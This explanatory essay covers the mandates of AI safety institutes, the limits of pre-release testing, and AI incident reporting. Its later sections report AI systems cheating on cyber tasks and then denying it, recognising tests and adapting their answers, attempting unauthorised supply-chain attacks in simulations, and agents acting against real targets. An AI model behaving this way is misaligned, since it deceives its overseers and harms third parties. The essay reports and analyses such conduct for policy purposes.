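# What an AI safety institute should do beyond safety testing

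## What AI safety institutes are and how their mandates were first drawn

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI systems. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Canada, Singapore and several other countries have since set up their own. The institutes employ mainly researchers and engineers, who examine new AI models, often before release. They report on what the models can do and how well their safeguards work, but most institutes cannot order a company to do anything.

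A government might want an AI safety institute to do more than safety testing. People have argued about what else these institutes should do since the first ones were founded, and the argument starts with their founding documents.

AI safety institutes are most concerned with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions, while a narrow one does a single job, such as reading X-rays. The frontier moves as capabilities improve, so models that were on it in 2023 no longer are. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, acknowledges that the term "frontier" is contested. It also includes narrow systems in the institute's scope if their potential for harm is high.

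### How an evaluation works

A model evaluation is a systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-related properties. In 2026, the institutes' international network completed common guidance on how to conduct these evaluations, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines the steps.

Suppose testers want to know whether a model would help an unskilled criminal break into a company's network. They first define the question and, ideally, the decision that depends on the answer. They then choose a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with agreed scoring. In this case, the tasks might involve breaking into a series of practice computers with known weaknesses. Finally, they choose the settings, such as how many attempts the model gets and how much computation it may use on each. Two teams that choose different settings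 can get very different scores from the same model, so much of the guidance deals with making results comparable.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Testers reword the instructions, supply tools and try again, because a poor score may reflect a poorly designed test rather than a weak model. They log what the model does throughout and use the logs to find faults in the test. To evaluate safeguards, testers attack the model's defences, by hand or with automated tools, and record which attacks succeed.

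The institute's evaluations produce evidence about AI systems' capabilities and defences. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the evaluations are not a pass/fail test, that the institute would not designate any system as "safe", and that it would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

### From a taskforce to an international network

The UK's AI Safety Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In November the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into a permanent institute. The institute took over research and evaluation, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the taskforce's work on finding uses for AI in public services and building up national AI capacity.

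The United States launched its institute at the same summit and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Japan followed in February 2024. The UK's AI Safety Institute, the first of them, wrote of its first year that there had been "no playbook" for what such a body should be.

Ten governments and the European Union then agreed to form an international network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* contains the founding mission statement, which lists four priorities, starting with research and testing. The network's members are Kenya and nine of the Seoul signatories: the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia and France. Germany and Italy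 also signed in Seoul but are not members.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. It had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in the summer of 2026.

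### The first wave

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) is the standard description of the early institutes. It counts seven jurisdictions that had something like a safety institute in the autumn of 2024, but these differed a good deal; the EU AI Office, for example, enforces a law. The paper therefore groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with shared characteristics.

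Bodies of this type are part of government, which gives them standing with companies and access to secret information that a private tester could not get. They are staffed by technical specialists and small enough to move fast. They deal only with the safety of advanced AI, and they have no regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues regard these last two limits as strengths. A body that does not impose penalties attracts less political conflict and needs less procedure, and companies have less reason to avoid working with it.

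The first wave of institutes has three core functions: research, standards and cooperation. The research is mostly empirical work on what models can do and how to make them safer. Standards work turns the results into guidelines and test procedures that others can follow. Cooperation includes agreements with companies, summits, and the international scientific report on AI safety that Britain commissioned at Bletchley. Evaluations contribute to all three functions. They make up much of the research, provide the raw material for standards, and give governments something concrete to exchange.

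The claim that evaluations were central to the first wave of institutes is based largely on the UK institute's work and the stated intentions of the American and Japanese institutes. When Araujo and colleagues wrote, only the UK institute had published substantial evaluation work. The American institute had a detailed programme and some early signs of testing. Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own, and planned to draw on tests developed elsewhere.

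The model also has a gap that matters for everything an institute might do beyond testing. Araujo and his co-authors find evaluations useful partly because a result can trigger an action decided in advance. But an institute without enforcement powers cannot take that action, so a company has to take it voluntarily or another authority has to compel the company to act.

Araujo and colleagues record three criticisms:

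- The institutes specialise too much. Critics make this charge from opposite sides. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, argued in 2024 that developers can game evaluations, that the tests cover bias and fairness poorly, and that testing a model in isolation tells little about its effects where people use it. Others, chiefly American interest groups, complain that attention to safety holds back innovation and national competitiveness.
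- They may duplicate existing institutions. International standards bodies already write technical standards, the United Nations already brings in China and developing countries, and each new institute risks repeating the general-purpose tests of the last.
- They stand too close to industry. An institute that depends on companies for access may go easy on them, and a working voluntary arrangement may weaken the appetite for binding rules.

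Araujo and his co-authors answer some of these criticisms better than others. In response to the first, they suggest that institutes publish an order of priorities, so that outsiders can see what comes later and why. This would reveal the omissions but not fix them. Their reply on duplication is more substantial. They argue that countries could specialise and that some overlap gives a second line of defence. On industry, they recommend transparency and leaving regulation to other agencies, though they acknowledge that putting expertise and legal powers in one agency could produce better rules.

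### What the first British mandate included

The British founding paper shows that the founders had not ruled out the wider functions. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and the paper's definition of AI safety covered physical, psychological, social and economic harms, deliberate or accidental, at any scale from one person to the whole world.

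The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing foundational safety research, and exchanging information with governments, companies, academics and the public. Early evaluations were to cover four areas. Three are familiar today: dual-use capabilities (such as help with cybercrime or weapons), the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, where a system deceives its operators or resists correction. The fourth was societal impacts, which covered psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy.

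Some of that work had to happen after release, because the department expected evaluations of societal impact to draw on usage data and incident reports, which don't exist until people are using a system. The department also said that, as part of its work on information exchange, the institute might support a process for academics and the public to report harms from deployed systems, and might collate and share data on how people use AI. The institute might also help set up a channel for companies to disclose information to the bodies responsible for public safety, where no regulator already provided for one.

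These were possibilities rather than duties, since the words "could" and "supporting" left room for another body, or nobody, to run the reporting scheme. The department was much firmer about the exclusions, writing that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not determine government regulation.

The American and Japanese mandates included less on societal effects. Araujo and colleagues report that the US institute set three goals in May 2024: to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices, and support the institutions and communities working on it. Its plans included tests before deployment and research on detecting synthetic content. Japan's institute was to survey the field, examine evaluation methods and create standards.

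### How the mandates changed

Peter Kyle, then Britain's Technology Secretary, renamed the UK body the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the risks the institute would now concentrate on: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the release, in which Kyle also said that its work "won't change".

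Ten days later, Kyle (2025) made a stronger version of the second claim in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament. He said that the new name better reflected the priorities that the team had "always focussed on". He added that the department handled bias and discrimination elsewhere, through a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, the independent checking of AI systems. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that same day, Kyle (2025) made the same division and added that the institute would test models wherever they came from, open or closed.

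Kyle's claim that nothing had changed was wrong about the founding mandate. The 2023 list explicitly included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* recalls that the launch promise had been to "explore all the risks", including social harms. Kyle had a better case about the testing. The evaluations that the institute reported in May 2024 covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents and attempts to get round safeguards, but not bias. The government had removed a task that the institute had hardly begun, at least in its published tests.

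That is still a loss if no one else takes up the task. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had co-written its 2024 critique, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for those harms. The government gave more reason for his worry in July 2026, when it broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Kyle had assigned to deal with them. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption, but names no new department for the fairness and assurance work.

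The AI Security Institute is part of the Cabinet Office, according to its current page. It describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and says that it develops and tests mitigations. Some research on people continued after the change of name. In June 2026 the institute published a benchmark, under the heading "Human Influence", of whether AI systems say they are AI when users ask.

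The United States changed its institute's mandate more bluntly. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The centre would be industry's main contact in government for testing and would sign voluntary agreements with developers. It would look for "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples, but the statement did not mention societal impacts. The centre would also assess foreign AI systems and resist what the department considered burdensome regulation abroad.

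The United States renamed its institute again in the autumn of 2026, for a different reason. In September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The institute's page is now titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its list of tasks repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

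The US centre has a narrow task list, but its work extends beyond testing models before release. The publications NIST lists include a study of how practitioners monitor AI systems after deployment, guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, and assessments of Chinese models already on the market. Publishing a study of monitoring, however, falls far short of running a monitoring service.

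### The functions in dispute

Five candidates for a wider mandate come up repeatedly. Most of them had some foothold in the British paper of 2023.

- Handling incidents. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm; a near miss is one in which it could have but did not. An institute could collect reports of both, investigate them and help with the response. The founding paper went as far as supporting a reporting process.
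- Measuring AI in use: how people use released systems, how those systems fail, and what they do to users and to society. The paper proposed to collate and share such data.
- Reducing data harms. These are harms to people from how companies collect data about them or train AI on it, from what a model reveals or infers about them, or from data that represents them badly. Privacy and bias were both on the original list, and ministers have since taken bias off it.
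- Informing the public and teaching AI literacy, the knowledge a person needs to use AI sensibly, judge its output and recognise its risks. The institute was to share findings with the public, but the paper gave it no teaching role.
- Regulating, whether for safety alone or for wider purposes, with statutory power to compel, forbid or penalise. This is the one function that the founders expressly ruled out.

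## What testing before release shows and what it misses

Proposals to give an AI safety institute more work rest on a common argument, that testing a model before release misses much of what determines whether it will hurt anyone. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* gave an early and full version of this argument on 17 May 2024, when the UK AI Safety Institute was six months old. Ada Lovelace Institute researchers had spoken to dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations or on safety in other industries, such as pharmaceuticals. They concluded that evaluations have some value for exploring what a model can do, but cannot establish that the model, or a product built on it, is safe for people in real conditions. They gave three reasons, some of which have held up better than others.

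### The three objections

The first objection is that developers can game the tests. A developer can train a model on the questions testers will use, or choose the tests on which the model does well. Both raise the score without making the model safer.

*Under the radar?* (2024), an Ada Lovelace Institute study based on published research and interviews with 16 experts, suggested a partial remedy, which is for governments to keep some tests and data secret. The UK institute already withholds some details of its methods to prevent gaming, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. A state tester with secret tests is therefore better placed than a company that assesses its own models. But secrecy does not address the choice of what to test. The Ada researchers complained that existing methods favour some risks over others and are especially bad at detecting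 effects on minority groups.

The second objection is that a test result applies only to the version tested. Developers keep changing a model afterwards, and they or their customers may fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, specialised set of data). Even small changes can alter its behaviour unpredictably or override its safety features. The Ada researchers feared a "bait-and-switch", in which the institute examines one model while billions of people use another.

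SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows both the problem and a way of handling it. The biosecurity group got access to OpenAI's latest flagship model on 26 October 2026 and tested several variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. One early variant, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests from the start. SecureBio received new launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report a week later. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

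If SecureBio had stopped at its preliminary findings of 30 October, it would have described a weakness that OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI kept sending new versions, so SecureBio could account for changes made before the release, but its results do not cover anything that OpenAI or its customers have changed since.

The Ada researchers thought the third objection was the most fundamental. They argued that a model's safety depends on how and where it is used. The makers of a cancer drug know fairly well who will take it and under what conditions, so a regulator can weigh its harms against its benefits for that use. Nobody can do the same for a general-purpose model, because its uses are open-ended. Testing GPT-4 reveals very little about the safety of an app built on it. To judge the app, testers would have to study it in its setting, including how it changes its users' behaviour.

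### How a well-tested model can still cause harm

To assess the third objection, suppose a company builds an app that answers patients' questions about medicines, using a frontier model that an institute has already tested. The model gave no useful help with weapons or cyber-attacks, and its safeguards held up well. It also did very well on a test of medical knowledge. Whenever testers asked whether someone on warfarin, a blood thinner, could take ibuprofen, it warned of the risk of serious bleeding.

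A patient who takes warfarin asks the app, "How much ibuprofen can I take for back pain?" The app stores the patient's list of medicines on another screen but does not pass it to the model. The model gives the usual adult dose and adds that anyone on other medicines should ask a pharmacist first. But the company has limited answers to thirty words, so the app cuts off the warning. The patient used to ring the pharmacy with such questions but stopped after getting the app. After taking ibuprofen for a week, the patient is in hospital with a bleed.

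The test results were all correct. The model had the relevant knowledge and would have used it if the app had supplied the list. The harm came from the missing list, the word limit and the patient's new habit, none of which is part of the model. The institute could repeat its tests with more attempts and better elicitation and still find nothing. Someone who tried the finished app with a few realistic patients might well spot the problem in an afternoon.

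Whoever tries out the app needs to know about medicines and patients more than about frontier AI. So the case supports the claim that model tests are not enough, but it does not yet show that an AI safety institute should do the rest.

### What the UK institute's tests have found

The AI Security Institute's record is the best evidence of what model tests can do. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and had shared most of the results only within government and with the companies.

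The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could, on average, complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' knowledge of chemistry and biology was well beyond that of people with PhDs. Safeguards were improving too, but every system the institute tested remained vulnerable, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

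The institute measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that this length had been doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five. Growth therefore rose from a little under threefold a year to more than fivefold. The strongest models released since February are improving faster still.

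The AI Security Institute tests hacking skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no route in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the institute's latest result, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in.

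GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But no security team was watching the simulated network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe the version the public can use.

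Some tests look at what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute gave it simulated cybersecurity tasks and watched for attacks that nobody had authorised. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model tried to tamper with software that other people rely on, and engaged in this kind of unauthorised activity more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

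### The case for concentrating on tests

These results support a strong defence of the narrow mandate. The first argument is that some kinds of misuse could do so much damage that learning about them afterwards would be of little use. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the developer needs to find out while it can still add a safeguard or hold the model back. SecureBio's test led to a fix of this kind.

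Timing matters even more for open-weight models, because their developers publish the model itself for anyone to run and alter, and cannot recall the copies. Tests of closed models give some warning of what open models will later be able to do. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap holds, people will be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills by about the middle of 2027, and then remove its safeguards. The Zero Energy result came from a test without safeguards, so although it is a poor guide to OpenAI's product, it is a fairly good preview of what attackers will soon have.

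The second part of the defence is that few other public bodies could do this work. Britain's AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament in October 2026 that the UK institute has more than 100 technical specialists. In that statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan argued that government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. The UK institute was the only well-resourced one of its kind, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). If its staff spent their time on medicines apps, it isn't clear who would replace them on cyber ranges.

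Finally, defenders can point out that sectoral regulators, which each have legal powers over a single field, are already responsible for harms that depend on context. An AI institute lacks their knowledge of how people use medicines, loans or aircraft.

This last step is the weakest. The patient in the example could have asked a general chatbot the same question, and because it isn't sold as a medical product, it is less clear which regulator would be responsible. A regulator that does have authority over a product may still lack engineers or access to the model inside it. The Ada researchers wanted the institute to work with these regulators, rather than replace them, on ways of testing products in particular settings. They suggested starting with tools the government was piloting, such as AI Red Box. Both sides would leave the final judgement on a medicines app to experts in medicines,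 but they disagree about how much time the institute should spend helping those experts.

Methods for testing AI systems in context are also unfinished. Two years after its critique, the Ada Lovelace Institute looked at how the public sector governs AI. It found limited evidence that current ways of checking AI systems work, and found it hard to measure effects on society, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026). An institute that moved staff from model tests to product tests would be replacing a method with known limits with a less developed one.

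Some critics go further than Ada and focus almost entirely on how people use AI. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, draw on their experience building a system of AI agents that values companies' shares. They consider it practically impossible to get hard guarantees from the technology, and want laws and company monitoring to control its use and consequences instead. That would suit the medicines app, whose maker has a licence or a reputation to lose, but it would do much less about a criminal with a downloaded model. The Ada researchers themselves accepted that some important safety measures belong in the model.

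The defence also assumes that the institute gets access to the models in time. According to the Ada researchers, three of the four leading developers had by May 2024 failed to give it the early access it had asked for. When testers did get access, they could usually only send the model questions and read its answers, without seeing its training data. Access has since improved. Narayan reported that the institute was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but ministers had spent the previous weeks negotiating with the companies and the US government to keep that access.

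### Models that recognise a test

In 2024 the worry was mostly that developers would game the tests, but testers now have the same worry about the models. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK institute had checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated. Most did not admit it when the testers asked.

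OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often recognise tests and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85 per cent of runs when the UK institute evaluated it. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher concludes that developers are losing the ability to learn how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching, and that models will increasingly look well behaved whether or not they are.

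How much this matters depends on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra got into Zero Energy, which proves it has the skill, whatever it believed about the network. A failure would be harder to interpret, since a model might hold back on purpose. The problem is worse for tests of conduct. A model that refrains from unauthorised attacks in a simulation may be doing what it thinks the examiner wants. An unauthorised attack is better evidence, though the model might have behaved differently if it had thought the targets were real.

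The institute learns more from realistic tests, but they can also endanger people outside the laboratory. In July 2026 it found out by accident what some models do to real targets, after giving AI agents, which are models that act on their own through software tools, access to the open internet for a cyber challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

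Tests just before release also come too late for risks that arise earlier, a limit the Ada researchers did not raise. Companies use their new models internally, including to build the next ones, before anyone outside has access. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development itself.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

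The institute's directors raised these worries with the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They added that there is no reliable evidence that these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also wrote that no known method ensures a model always acts as its developers intend.

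The directors' main concern was the automation of AI research. Faisal cites one of the figures they relied on, Anthropic's report that AI led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. As AI systems take over more of this work, development may speed up while people become less able to monitor it. The directors thought capabilities could advance faster than human oversight can keep up on the current course, though they called themselves "highly uncertain" about this.

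The letter concerns safety techniques in general, so it is not an admission that the institute's tests have failed, but it does weaken the case for testing in one respect. Finding a dangerous tendency before release is most useful if the developer can then remove it. OpenAI could make a model refuse a certain kind of request, but according to the directors, no developer can yet guarantee a model's behaviour as a whole. The tests also need work. In September, the Oxford researchers Osborne and Barez had called for better tools to measure AI safety in *Flying blind into the AI age* (2026).

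Burnham published the letter the next day and proposed four international guardrails, listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Testing models would help with the first and third guardrails, but testing alone could not achieve any of the four.

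### Two meanings of safety

Much of the argument about mandates is about what "safety" covers. In the narrow meaning, it covers the severe risks of the most advanced models, such as weapons, major cyber-attacks and loss of control. The governments at Bletchley Park concluded that powerful AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *Our First Year*, by the UK institute's leaders Ilott and Leung, repeated the phrase a year later.

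The Ada researchers used "AI safety" in the broad sense, to mean protecting people and society from the whole range of harms that AI systems cause, from a single failure or misuse to slow changes in how society works. It also meant giving people a way to challenge a harm and get redress. Under this meaning, the bleeding patient's case is a safety failure, and so is the case of an applicant whom a biased hiring tool turns away.

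Governments tend to define safety broadly when they describe the problem but narrowly when they assign the work. The UK institute's founding definition included social and economic harms, but in February 2025 the government said the institute would not focus on bias. Narayan's statement of October 2026 follows the same pattern. It opens with deepfake fraud and with "nudification" tools, which people use to humiliate and blackmail others. Its measures cover frontier testing, cyber-defence, runaway agents and ways of verifying developers' claims, but none is aimed at nudification.

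The meaning of "safety" that a government chooses settles much of the institute's mandate. Under the narrow meaning, biased data and public education, however important, are for other bodies to handle. Under the broad meaning, an institute that only tests frontier models ignores most of its subject, and it follows that it should work with sectoral regulators, backed by new legal powers, as the Ada researchers recommend.

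Even someone who cares only about catastrophic risks has reason to want evidence beyond test results, because models can recognise tests, developers change models after release, and some dangers arise inside the companies before release. Incident reports and monitoring of AI in use could supply some of that evidence, so the case for those two functions holds whether safety is defined narrowly or broadly. The case for having an institute work on data harms or AI literacy depends almost entirely on the broad definition.

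## Collecting, investigating and responding to AI incidents

An AI incident system would gather reports of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm, find the causes and get someone to fix them. Medicine and aviation have had such systems for decades. In AI, companies still make most of the decisions about incidents. Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that developers choose how, when and what to report after their agents break out of a test.

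### From a report to a correction

In the earlier example, a medicines app suggested a dose of ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin and cut off the warning. No one involved can see everything that happened. The hospital doctor sees a bleed and may never hear about the app. The app's maker sees an ordinary question and a short answer. The developer of the underlying model, if it checks, sees a full answer that includes the warning. An incident system therefore has to collect reports from several kinds of people and match them up. Usually, reporting is mandatory for companies and voluntary for everyone else.

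An incident reporting system also needs a definition of what to report. Suppose a chatbot shortens an answer and leaves out a warning about a dangerous drug combination. It is an incident if a patient takes the drugs and has a bleed, and a near miss if the patient calls the pharmacy first. Near misses are useful to collect because they often have the same causes as accidents and are more common. But a popular chatbot gives wrong answers all day, and a body that asked for a report of each one that might have hurt somebody would receive more than it could handle. A workable definition sets a minimum severity, such as an injury that needs hospital treatment, and names a few near misses that people should report anyway, which could include a missing warning about a dangerous drug combination.

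The report has to let a stranger reconstruct the event. For the medicines app, the form would ask for:

- the app and the model inside it, the version of each, and the date and time
- what the patient asked, what the model returned and what appeared on the screen
- what the app knew about the patient but did not pass to the model
- what happened to the patient, and who else might be at risk
- whether the fault is still there, and what the company has done about it

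Comparing the model's answer with what appeared on the screen would immediately reveal the word limit. For an agent, the form would also have fields for the tools and passwords it had, the outside systems it reached and who holds the logs.

Staff then sort the reports by urgency (triage). They merge duplicates, check whether the harm is continuing and decide who should act. An agent loose in someone else's network warrants a phone call within minutes. The shortened warning needs attention the same day, because other patients are using the app. Checking a complaint that a hiring tool seems to favour men may take months of statistical work.

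Investigators get the logs and try to reproduce the failure on the same version. They also need to look for what caused the immediate fault. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to describing AI agents as "going rogue" when they break into another company's systems, because the phrase treats the agents' autonomy as the cause and obscures the responsibility of the company that created the conditions for the breach. An investigator who wrote that "the AI omitted a warning" would make the same mistake about the medicines app, because the model gave the warning but the app's designers had left no room for it.

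Once investigators know the cause, they tell the app's maker and warn other companies whose products might have the same fault. If the maker refuses to change anything, a regulator may be able to force it to, but an institute without statutory powers can only advise. Finally, the investigators publish their findings without patients' names or commercial secrets. They may hold back a security flaw until the company has repaired it.

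### The proposal for adverse event reporting

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), by Gailmard, Spence and two other Stanford researchers, describes how the United States could build a system for reporting AI incidents. The researchers call this adverse event reporting, a term from drug safety. They drew on 21 studies of American reporting systems in public health, transport and digital security, and compared the design of 11 systems.

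Proponents of incident reporting argue that it would give regulators information they lack. Developers understand their products far better than officials do, and without evidence of real harms, politicians fall back on their existing beliefs about regulation. Companies' periodic statements about their own risks help little, because the companies choose what to include. They have less discretion when reporting incidents, because whether an incident happened is a matter of fact. Incident reporting also takes less money and staff to set up than licensing or auditing every developer.

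The main features of the proposal are these:

- The leading developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour that emerges in a model, and security breaches. Users, and companies that build on the models, could report lesser harms voluntarily.
- A company that reported promptly and openly would get some protection from punishment, unless it had been wilfully negligent.
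- Officials would review the list regularly and widen it as they learned what was going wrong.
- Reports would go through existing systems where possible. A failure in an AI medical device would go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, with a cross-reference for any other agency it concerned.
- Researchers and the public would have access to anonymised data.

The history of drug regulation suggests that safety testing should be supplemented by incident reporting. In the 1930s more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a drug its makers had never tested for safety. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, but it did not require drug companies to report adverse reactions to the FDA until 1962. Today reporting is mandatory for manufacturers and voluntary for doctors and patients. The FDA learns of problems from these reports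 without having to predict them, including mundane ones such as confusing labels.

Medicine also shows that reports need to be investigated as well as collected. In 1998 a group of academics started RADAR, a project to investigate individual cases of suspected drug reactions. They found dangers in cancer drugs and anticoagulants that neither clinical trials nor ordinary reporting had revealed, and did so faster than the FDA did alone. A small team that follows up a few unusual cases may be more useful than a large database that nobody reads closely.

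Pilots report near misses and mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Reporting shields them from civil liability and from FAA enforcement, including suspension of their flying certificates. Gailmard and colleagues credit this approach with a significant improvement in aviation's safety culture. Developers of automated driving systems face much stricter rules and must send the road safety regulator data on an accident within a day. A system for reporting AI incidents could combine the two approaches, protecting an engineer who admits to a badly isolated test while requiring the employer to report the break-in that followed.

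All this evidence is by analogy, because the 21 studies concern existing reporting systems, most of them for drugs, vehicles and computer networks. AI differs from drugs, for example, in that developers alter a model from month to month, while every tablet of a drug is the same. Reporting also depends on someone noticing that something happened, as Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge. A patient notices a bleed, but applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool each see only their own rejection. Reporting will probably work well for sudden, visible harms and badly for those that show up only in statistics.

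### How to find a signal in voluntary reports

Even with thousands of voluntary reports, analysts couldn't calculate how often each product fails, because they wouldn't know how many people used it. Drug-safety specialists partly get around the same difficulty by checking whether one kind of problem makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a product.

The measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

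[a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the product to the problem, and b is the number of reports that link the product to any other problem. For all other products in the database, c is the number of reports of the same problem and d is the number of reports of any other problem.

An AI safety institute might have a database of 2,000 reports about AI health apps. Staff would have read each report and given it a standard label, so that "it never told me about my blood thinner" and "interaction alert absent" count as the same problem. They might then want to know whether one app, PillPal, is unusually likely to leave out warnings about drug combinations.

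| | Missing warning | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| PillPal | a = 20 | b = 30 | 50 |
| All other health apps | c = 78 | d = 1,872 | 1,950 |

Missing warnings make up 20 of PillPal's 50 reports (40 per cent), compared with 78 of 1,950 (4 per cent) for the other apps. The ratio of these shares is 0.40/0.04 = 10. Drug-safety analysts commonly follow up a ratio of 2 or more if it rests on at least three reports and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation. PillPal's ratio of 10, based on 20 reports, easily meets this standard.

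The ratio of 10 is a reason for the staff to read these 20 reports first, but it does not show that PillPal is ten times as dangerous. They might find that one angry customer sent 15 of the reports, or that all 20 date from the week after an update that shortened the app's answers. In the second case, the update is probably the cause.

### How the numbers mislead

People report only some of what happens to them, and the proportion they report changes. Suppose PillPal is no worse than its rivals and 2 of its 50 reports, or 4 per cent, concern missing warnings, giving a ratio of 1. Then a newspaper runs a story about the app, and 18 people report missing warnings that they had not reported before. Now a is 20 and b is 48, so the share is 29 per cent and the ratio is 7.4, even though the app has not changed.

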